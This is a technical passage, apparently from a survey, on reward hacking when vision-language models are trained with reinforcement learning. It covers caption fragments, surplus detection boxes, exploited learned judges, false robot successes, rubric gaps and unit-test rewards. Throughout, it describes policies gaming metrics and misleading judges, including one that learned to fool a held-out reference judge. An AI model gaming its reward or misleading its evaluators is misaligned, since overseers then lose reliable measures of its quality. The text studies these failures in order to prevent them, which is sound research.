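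The policy does better to end a caption at "with a" than to risk naming an object. A phrase like "with a clock" introduces rarer, more heavily weighted runs of words, which lower the score more if no human caption contains them. CIDEr-D's length rule does little to discourage this ending. Two extra words lower the score by about 5 per cent if the caption already had the right length, and raise it if the caption was too short.

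A caption that stops at "with a" loses no score, because none of the word sequences being matched records where a caption ends. Rennie and colleagues solved the problem by counting the end of the caption as an extra word. "With a" followed by the end matches no properly finished human caption, and the model loses the credit it would have earned for ending on "tower". *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports the same kind of fragments in video captions, such as "a woman is talking to a". Adding the end marker to the human captions largely prevented them.

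Guo and colleagues restricted the policy without changing the reward. They collected every four-word sequence from the training captions and dropped those that occurred fewer than five times. During training, the model could choose only words that completed one of the remaining sequences. This reduced the choice at each step from more than 9,000 words to an average of 56, and the cut-off endings disappeared.

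The restriction lowered CIDEr by 5.1 points compared with unrestricted training, and BLEU-4 fell below that of the cleaned captions. The restriction also excludes good phrases that are rare in the training captions. Replacing the fixed list with a small language model, which excludes only very improbable words, recovered about half of the lost CIDEr.

Human readers preferred the restricted captions despite their lower score. In 1,000 comparisons between versions of the models that could attend to parts of the image, volunteers chose the restricted model's caption 400 times and the self-critical model's 251 times, and called the rest equal. But this remedy blocks only exploits that break the word list. The reward still favours fragments, whereas adding the end marker removes the reason to write them.

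### Boxes for everything the prompt names

Researchers usually score object detectors with mean average precision (mAP). For one category, the scorer goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident. A box is correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a set threshold and no earlier box has been matched to that true box. After each box, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true boxes found so far. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall. The COCO version of mAP averages this over the categories and ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

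Shen and colleagues used this metric as the reward for VLM-R1. Each training prompt listed the objects in the image and added one to three descriptions taken from other images. The COCO scoring program skips any category that has no true box in the images it is scoring. During training it scored one image at a time, so boxes for absent objects did not lower the reward. When the policy was unsure whether an object was present, drawing a box could only help its reward.

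In the final evaluation, the same program scored the whole test set at once. Every category then appeared in some image, so false boxes counted against the model. For example, a box wrongly labeled "zebra" in a street scene would lower the precision for zebras.

The metric has another weakness when a language model writes the boxes. The model gives no confidence for each box, so Shen and colleagues set every confidence to 1. The COCO program then keeps the boxes in the order it received them. It also uses the best precision available at each level of recall, so false boxes written after the last correct one don't lower the score. This fits an example in which the policy wrote both correct and incorrect boxes several times and still received a fairly high reward.

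The next table compares versions of the same three-billion-parameter model. The first three measures come from COCO images without the most crowded categories. OVDEval is a separate benchmark that uses detailed descriptions and deliberately misleading labels.

| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.5 | 53.15 | 39.40 | 26.50 |
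| Reward: average precision at IoU 0.50 only | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| Reward: mAP times a length factor | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Training on mAP left the model with a lower mAP than it had before training. Only the reward differs between the last three rows, which makes this unusually clear evidence of reward hacking. Om AI Lab reports in a web article about the project that when the reward was average precision at IoU 0.50, the policy quickly reached high training scores but had poor mAP in evaluation.

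The exact gain in precision is less certain. The article and the running text of the technical report both give 57.57 instead of 67.34 for the model with the length factor, and the article gives 50.93 for the untrained model. Precision improved on either set of figures.

On OVDEval, the model trained on mAP and the one trained with the length factor differed most in recognising names. They scored 10.5 and 55.0 respectively on celebrities, but 39.6 and 42.9 on positions. A policy that draws a box for every name in the prompt probably loses the most points where several names could fit one face.

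The exploitation was visible during training in the length of the outputs, which became far too long when average precision was the reward, especially without a KL penalty. An earlier account of the project, *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), compares token counts after training on COCO images. Outputs under 3,000 tokens averaged 140 tokens for the original model, 192 after supervised fine-tuning and 241 after reinforcement learning on mAP. The original model produced 281 outputs of 3,000 tokens or more, compared with 238 after supervised fine-tuning and 534 after reinforcement learning.

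### The length factor and what it leaves free

The repair multiplies mAP by a factor that depends on the number of boxes:

s = min(1, number of true boxes / number of predicted boxes)

With 3 true boxes and 9 predicted ones, s is 3/9, or one third. An output with a mAP of 0.60 then earns a reward of 0.20. If the policy drops six useless boxes, its reward rises to 0.60.

With this factor, the policy began to list in its written reasoning which objects were present, and only then drew boxes. Shen and colleagues present this as an emergent insight. The new reward also encourages it, since each box for an absent object can now lower the score.

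The factor counts boxes without checking whether they are correct. If an image has three true boxes and the policy finds two, it can add one false box without the factor penalizing it. The count also combines all categories, so a false box for an absent cat can make up for a missed dog. The mAP term doesn't penalize the false cat box when it scores a single image. The policy can therefore still add false boxes without penalty until its total reaches the true number of objects, although it has to guess that number.

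Penalising surplus output can also make a policy too cautious. In a 32-billion-parameter model, training with the length factor raised precision by 16.8 points but recall by only 1.1. *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* instead tested a penalty for repeated patterns in the output. Precision hardly changed (76.95 to 77.08), but recall fell from 59.11 to 57.98 and mAP from 29.3 to 28.8.

### Three ways to average over boxes

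Other developers avoid mAP and score the boxes directly. *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2025 method Visual-RFT. Its main detection reward is the average IoU of all predicted boxes, where a box without a valid match counts as zero. *VisionReasoner* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) first pairs predicted and true boxes one to one. Each pair with an IoU above 0.5 then earns 1/max(N, K), where N is the number of true boxes and K is the number of predicted boxes.

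Suppose an image contains three objects of one category. The policy can box two of them accurately, with an IoU of 0.92 each, and the third roughly, with an IoU of 0.62. The table shows the reward for each of three possible outputs.

| Output | Average IoU | 1/max(N, K) per match | mAP | mAP with length factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accurate box | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All three boxes | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
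| All three, followed by six false boxes | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Rewarding average IoU encourages the model to leave out boxes. A single box scores higher than a complete answer because the average covers only the boxes that the model writes. Dropping a box raises the expected reward whenever its expected IoU is below the average of the others, and repeating this leaves only the box with the highest expected IoU. Visual-RFT++ also rewards well-judged confidence, but it averages that reward over the written boxes too. If the model is fully confident in its correct boxes, this term is the same for the first two outputs and doesn't remove the incentive to omit boxes.

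With mAP, the risk is that the policy writes too many boxes. The six false boxes don't lower the score of 0.70 when they come last, but would lower it to 0.20 if they came first. Dividing by max(N, K) penalises both too few and too many boxes, and here the single box and the cluttered output both score 0.33. However, when the policy has written fewer boxes than there are objects, an extra guess doesn't lower the score, as with the length factor.

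Visual-RFT++ shows that training does not have to follow these theoretical incentives. With eight training images for each of eight COCO categories, reinforcement learning raised the mAP of a two-billion-parameter model from 19.6 to 47.4, while supervised fine-tuning reached 30.2. A policy that had learned to write only its safest box would probably not have improved that much. However, the training lasted only 200 steps, so the result is only weak evidence about longer runs.

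VisionReasoner's results are also consistent with its more balanced reward. The model counts objects by drawing boxes around them, so missing or extra boxes make the count wrong. It averaged 76.7 per cent accuracy on counting tests, compared with 63.6 per cent for the model it started from.

*Vision-R1* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models can omit objects in practice. It adds a precision reward, based on average IoU, to a recall reward, the share of true objects found. The paper also tests a version without the recall reward, but with an added reward for producing exactly the right number of boxes, to stop the model from writing endless redundant ones. Average recall still fell from 52.2 to 49.6, although mAP rose from 40.2 to 41.5. With the recall reward, both improved, to 54.2 and 42.1.

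### Raising the bar during training

A fixed IoU threshold gives no extra reward for improving a box that already passes. In VisionReasoner's IoU reward, a box with an IoU of 0.51 earns as much as one with 0.95, although a separate reward for corner positions favours the better box. Zhan and colleagues tried to keep policies from producing rough boxes by making the reward rules stricter during training.

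In the first phase, a box gets no credit if its IoU is below 0.5, credit equal to its IoU from 0.5 up to 0.75, and full credit from 0.75. In the second phase, the two thresholds rise to 0.75 and 0.9, so a box with an IoU of 0.60 drops from 0.60 credit to none, and one with an IoU of 0.80 drops from full credit to 0.80. The same rule applies to recall, the share of true objects found, so in the second phase an output that finds fewer than three quarters of the objects gets no recall reward.

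The next table shows the effect on Griffon-G-7B, a vision-language model that was already good at detection. Recall here is COCO's average recall with up to 100 boxes per image.

| When the rules tighten | mAP | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40.2 | 52.2 |
| After a third of training | 41.5 | 54.6 |
| Halfway | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| Never | 39.9 | 56.7 |

Without tightening, the model found the most objects but ended 0.3 points below its original mAP. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to a large number of low-quality boxes. The drop is small, so the comparison with the other schedules is more convincing.

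Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was much weaker at detection, did best when the rules never tightened. A weak model may need credit for rough boxes because it produces few good ones. Once a model can produce better boxes, it can exploit that credit. The right schedule for tightening the rules can therefore depend on the model.

### Growing lists of emotion words

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-R1*, found a similar excess in a task without boxes. They trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a video, without a fixed vocabulary. To compare the list with human labels, their metric reduces different forms of a word to one base form and replaces synonyms with a single word. It then groups related emotions using five "emotion wheels", diagrams that sort specific feelings under broader ones. After removing duplicates, it combines precision and recall into one score.

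The policy learned to write long lists of emotion words. "Happy" and "joyful" are grouped as a single emotion, so adding the second word doesn't lower precision. A word from a wrong group does lower precision, but each additional word also has a chance of matching a human label. The long lists slowed the model down and were harder to read.

Lian and colleagues tested three penalties, each of which multiplies the score by a factor when the predicted list is longer than the human one. The table gives each penalty's factor for three human labels and nine predicted words, and its result on their main test set.

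| Penalty | Factor for 3 labels and 9 words | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log(labels) / log(words) | 0.50 | 68.05 |
| labels / words | 0.33 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (words − labels + 1) | 0.14 | 67.44 |

The second penalty uses the same formula as VLM-R1's length factor. All three penalties ended the overlong lists, but the strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training. The logarithmic penalty is always the mildest when there are three or more human labels, but with fewer it can be stricter than the second penalty. With only one label, the logarithm of the label count is zero, so any longer list gets no reward.

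The model without a penalty kept the highest test score because the test used the same metric as the reward. The captioning scores also failed to penalize the exploit, and deleting the fragments lowered them. In VLM-R1, by contrast, the exploit lowered the test score because the evaluation penalized false boxes, which the training reward did not.

In all these cases, the policy made an error that the metric did not penalize. Which errors go unpenalized often depends on what the metric averages over. If it averages over what the model writes, as the average IoU does, leaving out a difficult object does not lower the score. If it checks only whether the true objects appear somewhere in the output, adding extra objects does not lower the score either. Extra text would likewise go unpenalized in a page transcription scored only by whether the expected passages are present, which is one reason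 developers add limits on length. Counting both predicted and true objects, as VisionReasoner does, prevents both problems, but only for the things it counts. CIDEr already compared captions in both directions and had a rule on length, but it did not include the end of a sentence in the comparison.

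## Learned reward models and vision-language judges

When a model converts a picture of a chart into plotting code, many different programs can be correct. Edit distance on the code is a poor score for this task, because two programs can draw the same chart with almost no lines in common, and changing a single number can reverse a trend. Developers can instead run the code and compare the resulting picture with the original, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison is little better, since moving the title down two pixels changes many pixels without changing any information. No simple formula measures whether two charts look the same to a reader, so developers use a trained model to score the comparison.

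### Embeddings, scalar scores and written verdicts

The simplest option is an existing image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector of numbers. CLIP learned its vectors from pictures paired with captions, and DINO from pictures alone. The reward is the similarity between the vectors of the two pictures being compared, often computed with the same cosine formula that CIDEr applies to word counts. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) objects that these encoders learn to ignore shifts and changes of scale, because a photographed dog is still a dog wherever it appears in the frame. This is a problem for charts, where moving a point changes the measurement it represents.

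A scalar reward model is trained for the purpose. Its training data are pairs of outputs from which a person or a stronger model has picked the better one. In the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers output *i* to output *j* depends on the difference between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

An output that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The trained model gives each output a single score without explaining it.

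A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict. The verdict can be a yes or no, a choice between two outputs, or a list of errors that a program converts into a number. A list lets developers see what the judge counted as an error.

### How a policy finds a judge's errors

A learned judge is most reliable on outputs similar to its training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such outputs. It also makes outputs that the judge overrates more common and those it underrates rarer. A judge whose errors cancel out at the start of reinforcement learning can therefore come to overrate most of the policy's outputs.

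Suppose all transcriptions of a page deserve about the same score, but the judge adds 0.3 to any that has a certain habit, and one in 1,000 has it. On the initial policy's outputs, the judge is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If training fully maximised the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the policy would end at

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model and r(y) the reward for output y. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, an extra 0.3 multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(7.5), or about 1,800. The habit would then appear in 64 per cent of transcriptions. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1 and so makes the pull stronger.

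To exploit an error in the reward, the policy must be able to produce it repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming, and concluded that this ability matters more than how often the reward is wrong. In one study, a model still reached 72 per cent accuracy when the reward was flipped at random on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent without the flips. In another, a checker with a planted flaw accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

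Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured reward hacking of learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the large model's score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and later declined. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger reward models gave better results, while policy size mattered little across the two sizes tested.

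Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their idealised model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain in quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If all responses are relevant, 1,000 comparisons cap the gain at 3.9σ and a million cap it at 5.4σ, so a thousand times more data raises the ceiling by only 38 per cent. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling and can make things worse. The formula closely fitted their experiments on text, which selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not run reinforcement learning.

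Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a more accurate judge often does not train a better policy. They trained judges of creative writing to agree with a large reference judge, then used them to train policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

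In one run, the reference judge's rating of the policy rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. The judge used to train that policy agreed with the reference judge on 83.2 per cent of the test pairs. An untrained version of the same judge agreed on only 60.0 per cent, yet the policy trained with it was rated 542 at the same step. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges also differed in how they were trained, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Larger judges helped, including judges larger than the policy.

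All these studies measure true quality with another model, which a policy can mislead as well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that did not reason, the training score rose while the reference judge's score fell, as in 2022. With reasoning judges, both scores rose, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the policy had learned a way of writing that misled the reference judge too. A rising score from a held-out judge is therefore weaker evidence of true quality than it appears, especially after long training.

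### Visual-ERM: a judge that lists visual errors

Liu, Ding and colleagues built their judge, Visual-ERM, for three tasks: turning charts into Python code, tables into Markdown, and vector drawings into SVG, a text format for graphics. It is a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. A program renders the policy's code as a picture, and the judge compares that picture with the original without seeing the code.

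Training the model required pairs of pictures with known differences. Some pairs came from strong models inserting errors into correct code, and others from a weaker model attempting the task and making its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then described each difference by category, location and severity. A severity of 1 is a small blemish, such as a slightly different shade; 2 is an error that someone must correct before relying on the picture; and 3 is a serious error, such as a reversed trend. Automatic checks removed some faulty descriptions, leaving 104,000 examples for charts, 125,000 for tables and 111,000 for drawings.

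During reinforcement learning, a program adds up the severities of the errors that the judge lists for a rollout. It divides this sum S by the largest sum for the same task in the batch and subtracts the result from one:

r_judge = 1 − S / (S_max + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Code that renders earns 1 extra point. If the worst output in the batch has a total of 12, a chart with one severe and one minor error has S = 4 and earns about 1 + 0.67 = 1.67.

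When every rollout in a group renders, dividing by S_max has no effect under GRPO, because it shrinks all the group's rewards by the same factor. Only the severity sums then matter. Three slightly wrong colours add up to 3, the same as one reversed trend, so those two charts get the same reward. An error that the judge overlooks does not lower the reward.

The judge often overlooks things or misdescribes them, which leaves many errors for a policy to discover. On a benchmark of 1,335 picture pairs with expert-checked annotations, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 42.1. That is good by current standards. The model it was built from scored 5.3, one about thirty times larger scored 29.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.6.

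### What the comparison with TEDS and DINO supports

Liu, Ding and colleagues give two cases in which an older reward fails. A table scored 0.92 on TEDS although its header levels and some of its numbers were wrong. A chart had a DINO similarity above 0.99 although its colour scale, bubble positions and vertical axis differed from the original. Visual-ERM listed the errors in both. These cases show that the rewards are misspecified, but they don't show that a policy exploited them.

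Liu, Ding and colleagues trained chart-to-code policies with a text-based reward, DINO similarity or Visual-ERM, and plotted the reward over time. The first two curves rose quickly and flattened, while the Visual-ERM curve kept rising. The researchers interpreted the flattening as consistent with reward hacking.

The reward curves cannot show which explanation is right. A reward also flattens when the policy has learned all it can from it, and a similarity score that exceeds 0.99 on a visibly wrong chart has little room to rise. A steady rise is not evidence for Visual-ERM either, because an exploited judge also produces a rising reward. Only a measure that was not used in training can distinguish the two explanations. The next table gives the average benchmark scores.

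| Task and starting model | Before | DINO reward | TEDS reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | not reported | 78.0 |
| Charts, VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | not reported | 77.5 |
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Drawings, VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | 86.3 | not reported | 91.6 |

On charts, the DINO reward raised the first model's score by 6.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Visual-ERM, and gave the second model half the gain that Visual-ERM did. The policy therefore improved substantially on the same task for which the paper shows a flattening curve. The paper calls the gains in those curves illusory, but its main evidence for that comes from tables. Its suggestion that fine-grained visual rewards are "necessary" for such training is also hard to reconcile with the first row.

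Part of the gain on charts comes from code that runs more often, which can be tested without a judge. When the first model had to reproduce a chart directly, the share of its programs that ran rose from 82.2 per cent to 90.8 per cent with DINO and 92.5 per cent with Visual-ERM. The benchmark's score for low-level elements such as text and colour rose from 62.7 to 71.1 with DINO and 74.4 with Visual-ERM. If programs that fail to run score zero, the average among those that ran rose only from 76 to 78 with DINO and 80 with Visual-ERM, and about two thirds of Visual-ERM's gain on this score would come from code running more often. The benchmark's other score is a rating by a GPT model. A GPT model also labelled Visual-ERM's training data, so the rating and Visual-ERM may favour the same outputs.

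Tables are where DINO did real damage. The next table breaks down the averages, using OmniDocBench and the pass-or-fail table tests of olmOCR-bench.

| Reward | TEDS | Edit distance (lower is better) | Table tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 78.9 | 23.2 | 75.3 |
| DINO | 62.2 | 37.0 | 71.7 |
| TEDS | 79.2 | 31.6 | 78.6 |
| Visual-ERM | 81.4 | 20.7 | 78.1 |

Everything got worse with the DINO reward. A table consists mostly of small text, which the encoder barely captures, so the policy could read less accurately with little loss of similarity. The results on drawings fit this explanation too, since training on DINO lowered a pixel-based similarity score from 81.1 to 76.9 but slightly raised the CLIP score, another embedding similarity.

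The evidence against using TEDS as a reward is weaker than it looks from the average scores. Training on TEDS raised the TEDS score by only 0.3 points, even though the training reward rose steadily, and it made edit distance much worse. But the resulting model passed slightly more of the pass-or-fail tests than the model trained with Visual-ERM, so part of the worsening in edit distance may come from harmless changes in formatting. *DocPO*, described above, got better results with a modified TEDS.

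Visual-ERM was the best reward in this comparison on every average. An update with it took 0.17 hours, slightly longer than with TEDS (0.15) and less than with DINO (0.24). The trained models also kept their scores on general questions about charts and documents.

The comparison does not test the effect of long training. The chart policy trained on 11,000 pictures in batches of 256, so one pass takes about 43 updates. Liu, Ding and colleagues do not report a run continued until an independent measure stopped improving. Over-optimisation often appears after more than 43 updates. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight known biases in a text judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

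### A robot that earned reward without succeeding

A clearer case of a vision-language judge failing in training comes from robotics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that watches a video of a robot arm, reads a one-line instruction and answers whether the task is complete. The answer, a one or a zero, is the only reward. In a simulated task where the arm must fit a nut over a peg, the reward rose during training while the true success rate stayed at zero, averaged over five runs.

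The simulator records true success, so this result does not depend on a second judge. The judge tended to report success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the object. Picking up an object is much easier than placing it, so the policy found the false success first, and the reward gave it no incentive to continue. A pass-or-fail reward does not prevent this, because the judge can still pass an incomplete attempt.

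Their repair, called Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's weights alone and rewrites its instruction. It begins with a handful of demonstrations, three per task in simulation. Cutting each video off at every moment yields many clips, nearly all of which show an unfinished task. A second model sees a demonstration together with examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the proposal if it raises

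(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The weight is small because a false success reinforces the wrong behaviour, whereas a missed success mostly slows learning. But the small weight also means the search can get stuck, because a judge that always answers no scores 1.00 and a perfect judge scores only 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search ten times from different starting points and take the best instruction.

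For a task in which the arm moves a can, the judge given the original instruction accepted 26.1 per cent of unfinished clips and all finished ones, for a score of 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8 per cent of finished ones, for a score of 1.007. The new instructions describe what success looks like, such as a mug standing fully under the coffee machine. Some describe what the judge appears to detect rather than what is there, such as a "red stick" that is actually blue.

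The zero needs some caution because it was measured on the same clips the method used to choose the instruction. Those clips show an expert on the way to success, and a policy in training can fail in ways that no expert does. The better evidence is that policies trained with the new instructions succeeded more often, by up to 40 per cent in simulation. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy succeeded as often as one trained on a hand-written success criterion.

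### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

Even a judge that made no mistakes could reward the wrong thing if its instructions left something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated this problem from judge error. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The tasks did not involve images, but developers can score a caption or a chart description in the same way.

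To find misapplied criteria, they compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models that used the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

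On an external medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92.1 per cent. This difference is little help in predicting how far the two runs would diverge.

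The most common mistake, a third of all cases, was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one. A judge could make the same mistake with "the axis starts at zero and is labelled in euros" by giving credit to a chart whose axis starts at zero but isn't labelled in euros. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

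Another comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that the rubrics were missing criteria. They asked the panel to compare the original medical model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

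The rubrics' composition probably explains this. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. Adding material could therefore raise the reward with little risk of a penalty, much as extra boxes did under VLM-R1's mAP reward. A judge that applied the criteria more faithfully would not help, because the list of criteria is incomplete.

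The evidence for that explanation is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once. The panel that preferred the original answers consists of models, which may be biased toward answers of a certain length.

### What several judges can and cannot add

Averaging the scores of several judges weakens an exploitable error that only one of them makes. In the example with the rare habit, suppose that one of three judges adds the undeserved 0.3. The average rises by 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 12 instead of 1,800, and the habit ends up in 1.2 per cent of outputs instead of 64 per cent. If all three judges make the same error, averaging does not reduce it.

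Judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 votes, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could bring it above 2.6. On 51 questions all nine were wrong, which would have happened less than once if their errors had been independent.

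The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. These tests used fixed questions, and Gupta and Joshi note that none of the work on combining judges that they surveyed includes a test inside reinforcement learning.

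Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator with rewards from a learned model of human preference, from an object detector that checks for the requested objects, and from both together. The preference model alone led to garish colours, and the detector alone led to plain, less realistic scenes. Combining them raised the score on an independent benchmark to 0.379, compared with 0.359 and 0.329 for the separate rewards.

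But the images still contained duplicated limbs and distorted objects, because neither reward penalised them. Hong and colleagues then tested eight common reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one distorted and one undistorted image. The models scored the undistorted image higher in 39 to 68 per cent of cases, counting ties as half; guessing would give 50 per cent. Including more of these models in the average would have added little information about distortions.

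A judge for the specific defect worked better. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to tune the instruction given to a vision-language model, then added the model's score to the two rewards. The benchmark's realism score rose from 0.48 to 0.58, although its aesthetic score fell from 0.60 to 0.52. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also describes combining several rewards and still having to add detectors for particular exploits. Such detectors cover only defects that someone has already noticed, such as garbled writing in images whose prompts had asked for no text.

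## Replacing the score with pass-or-fail tests

A program can also score a transcription by checking individual facts about the page, for example that the cell with "0.4" is to the right of the cell with "moOCR". Programmers call such small pass-or-fail checks unit tests. Poznanski and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) first used them to grade finished systems in olmOCR-bench, then used the same kind of test as the training reward for olmOCR 2, a transcription model with seven billion parameters.

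### Pages with a known answer

Reinforcement learning needs far more tests than people can write by hand. A strong model could transcribe real pages and a program could turn the transcriptions into tests, but every misreading would then produce a test that fails a correct answer. Poznanski and colleagues avoid this by training on a new picture instead of the original page:

1. They sample a page with difficult content from a real PDF, such as a mathematical paper.
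2. Claude Sonnet 4, a general vision-language model from Anthropic, describes the layout, including columns, tables, images, headers and footers.
3. The same model writes HTML code that reproduces the page at its original dimensions.
4. A browser renders the code as a picture, and the model compares this with the original page and corrects the code.
5. A program derives tests from the final code.

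The policy's only input is the rendered picture. Suppose the original page gives a rent of 1,250 and Claude misreads it as 7,250. The new picture then shows 7,250 and the test expects 7,250, so a policy that reads the picture correctly passes. Ai2's *olmOCR 2* (2025), the article that announced the model, gives this as the reason transcription errors do not corrupt the training signal. This works only for text that is legible in the new picture. Words that overlap or run off the edge would still be in the code, so a test could require them.

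The pipeline cost about 12 cents per page. It produced 2,186 pages with 30,381 tests, or about 14 per page, of six types.

| Test | The transcription passes if |
|---|---|
| Presence | a given phrase appears exactly |
| Absence | a given phrase, such as a page number, does not appear |
| Reading order | one passage comes before another, in some cases with no third passage between them |
| Table cell | a cell with a given value has the right position relative to another cell |
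| Formula | the rendered symbols have the same relative positions as in the reference |
| Robustness | it contains no long repetitions and no characters from the wrong language |

The HTML makes most of these tests easy to generate. Claude puts headers and footers in their own tags, so the program can turn their text into absence tests. The program also copies formulas from the HTML, samples table cells at random and takes the reading order from the order of the elements.

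### Training on the share of tests passed

Poznanski and colleagues began reinforcement learning with a model they had fine-tuned on 267,962 transcribed pages. The model wrote 28 transcriptions of each synthetic page, and the reward for each transcription was the fraction of the page's tests it passed. A transcription that passed four of six tests would receive a reward of 0.67.

Two further rewards concern the format. The first is 1 if the transcription finishes with an end-of-output marker and 0 otherwise, which discourages endless repetition. The second ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the output begins with information about the page, such as its language and whether it needs rotating.

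Each training run went through the pages once. The researchers did six runs with different random seeds and averaged the weights of the resulting models, a technique known as souping.

In the earlier example of a 2,000-character page, the four rollouts combined a right or wrong number with one of two valid caption positions. Suppose the page has 14 tests, one of which checks the number and none of which depends on where the caption is placed.

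| Number | Caption | Advantage with edit distance | Tests passed | Advantage with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | as in the reference | +1.004 | 14 of 14 | +1 |
| wrong | as in the reference | +0.996 | 13 of 14 | −1 |
| right | other valid place | −0.996 | 14 of 14 | +1 |
| wrong | other valid place | −1.004 | 13 of 14 | −1 |

With tests, the update teaches the model to get the number right without teaching it where to put the caption. This depends on the page's tests. If none covers the number, all four rollouts tie and the model learns nothing. If an order test requires the caption to come before the paragraph, the model is again penalized for the other valid position. A program that takes the order from the HTML could generate such a test.

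Pass-or-fail tests also help with tables and formulas. In the table example from Poznanski and colleagues, the output with different bold markup passes and the one with two swapped cells fails, although edit distance rated the swapped one as better. A formula whose code nearly matches the reference but renders differently gets no reward.

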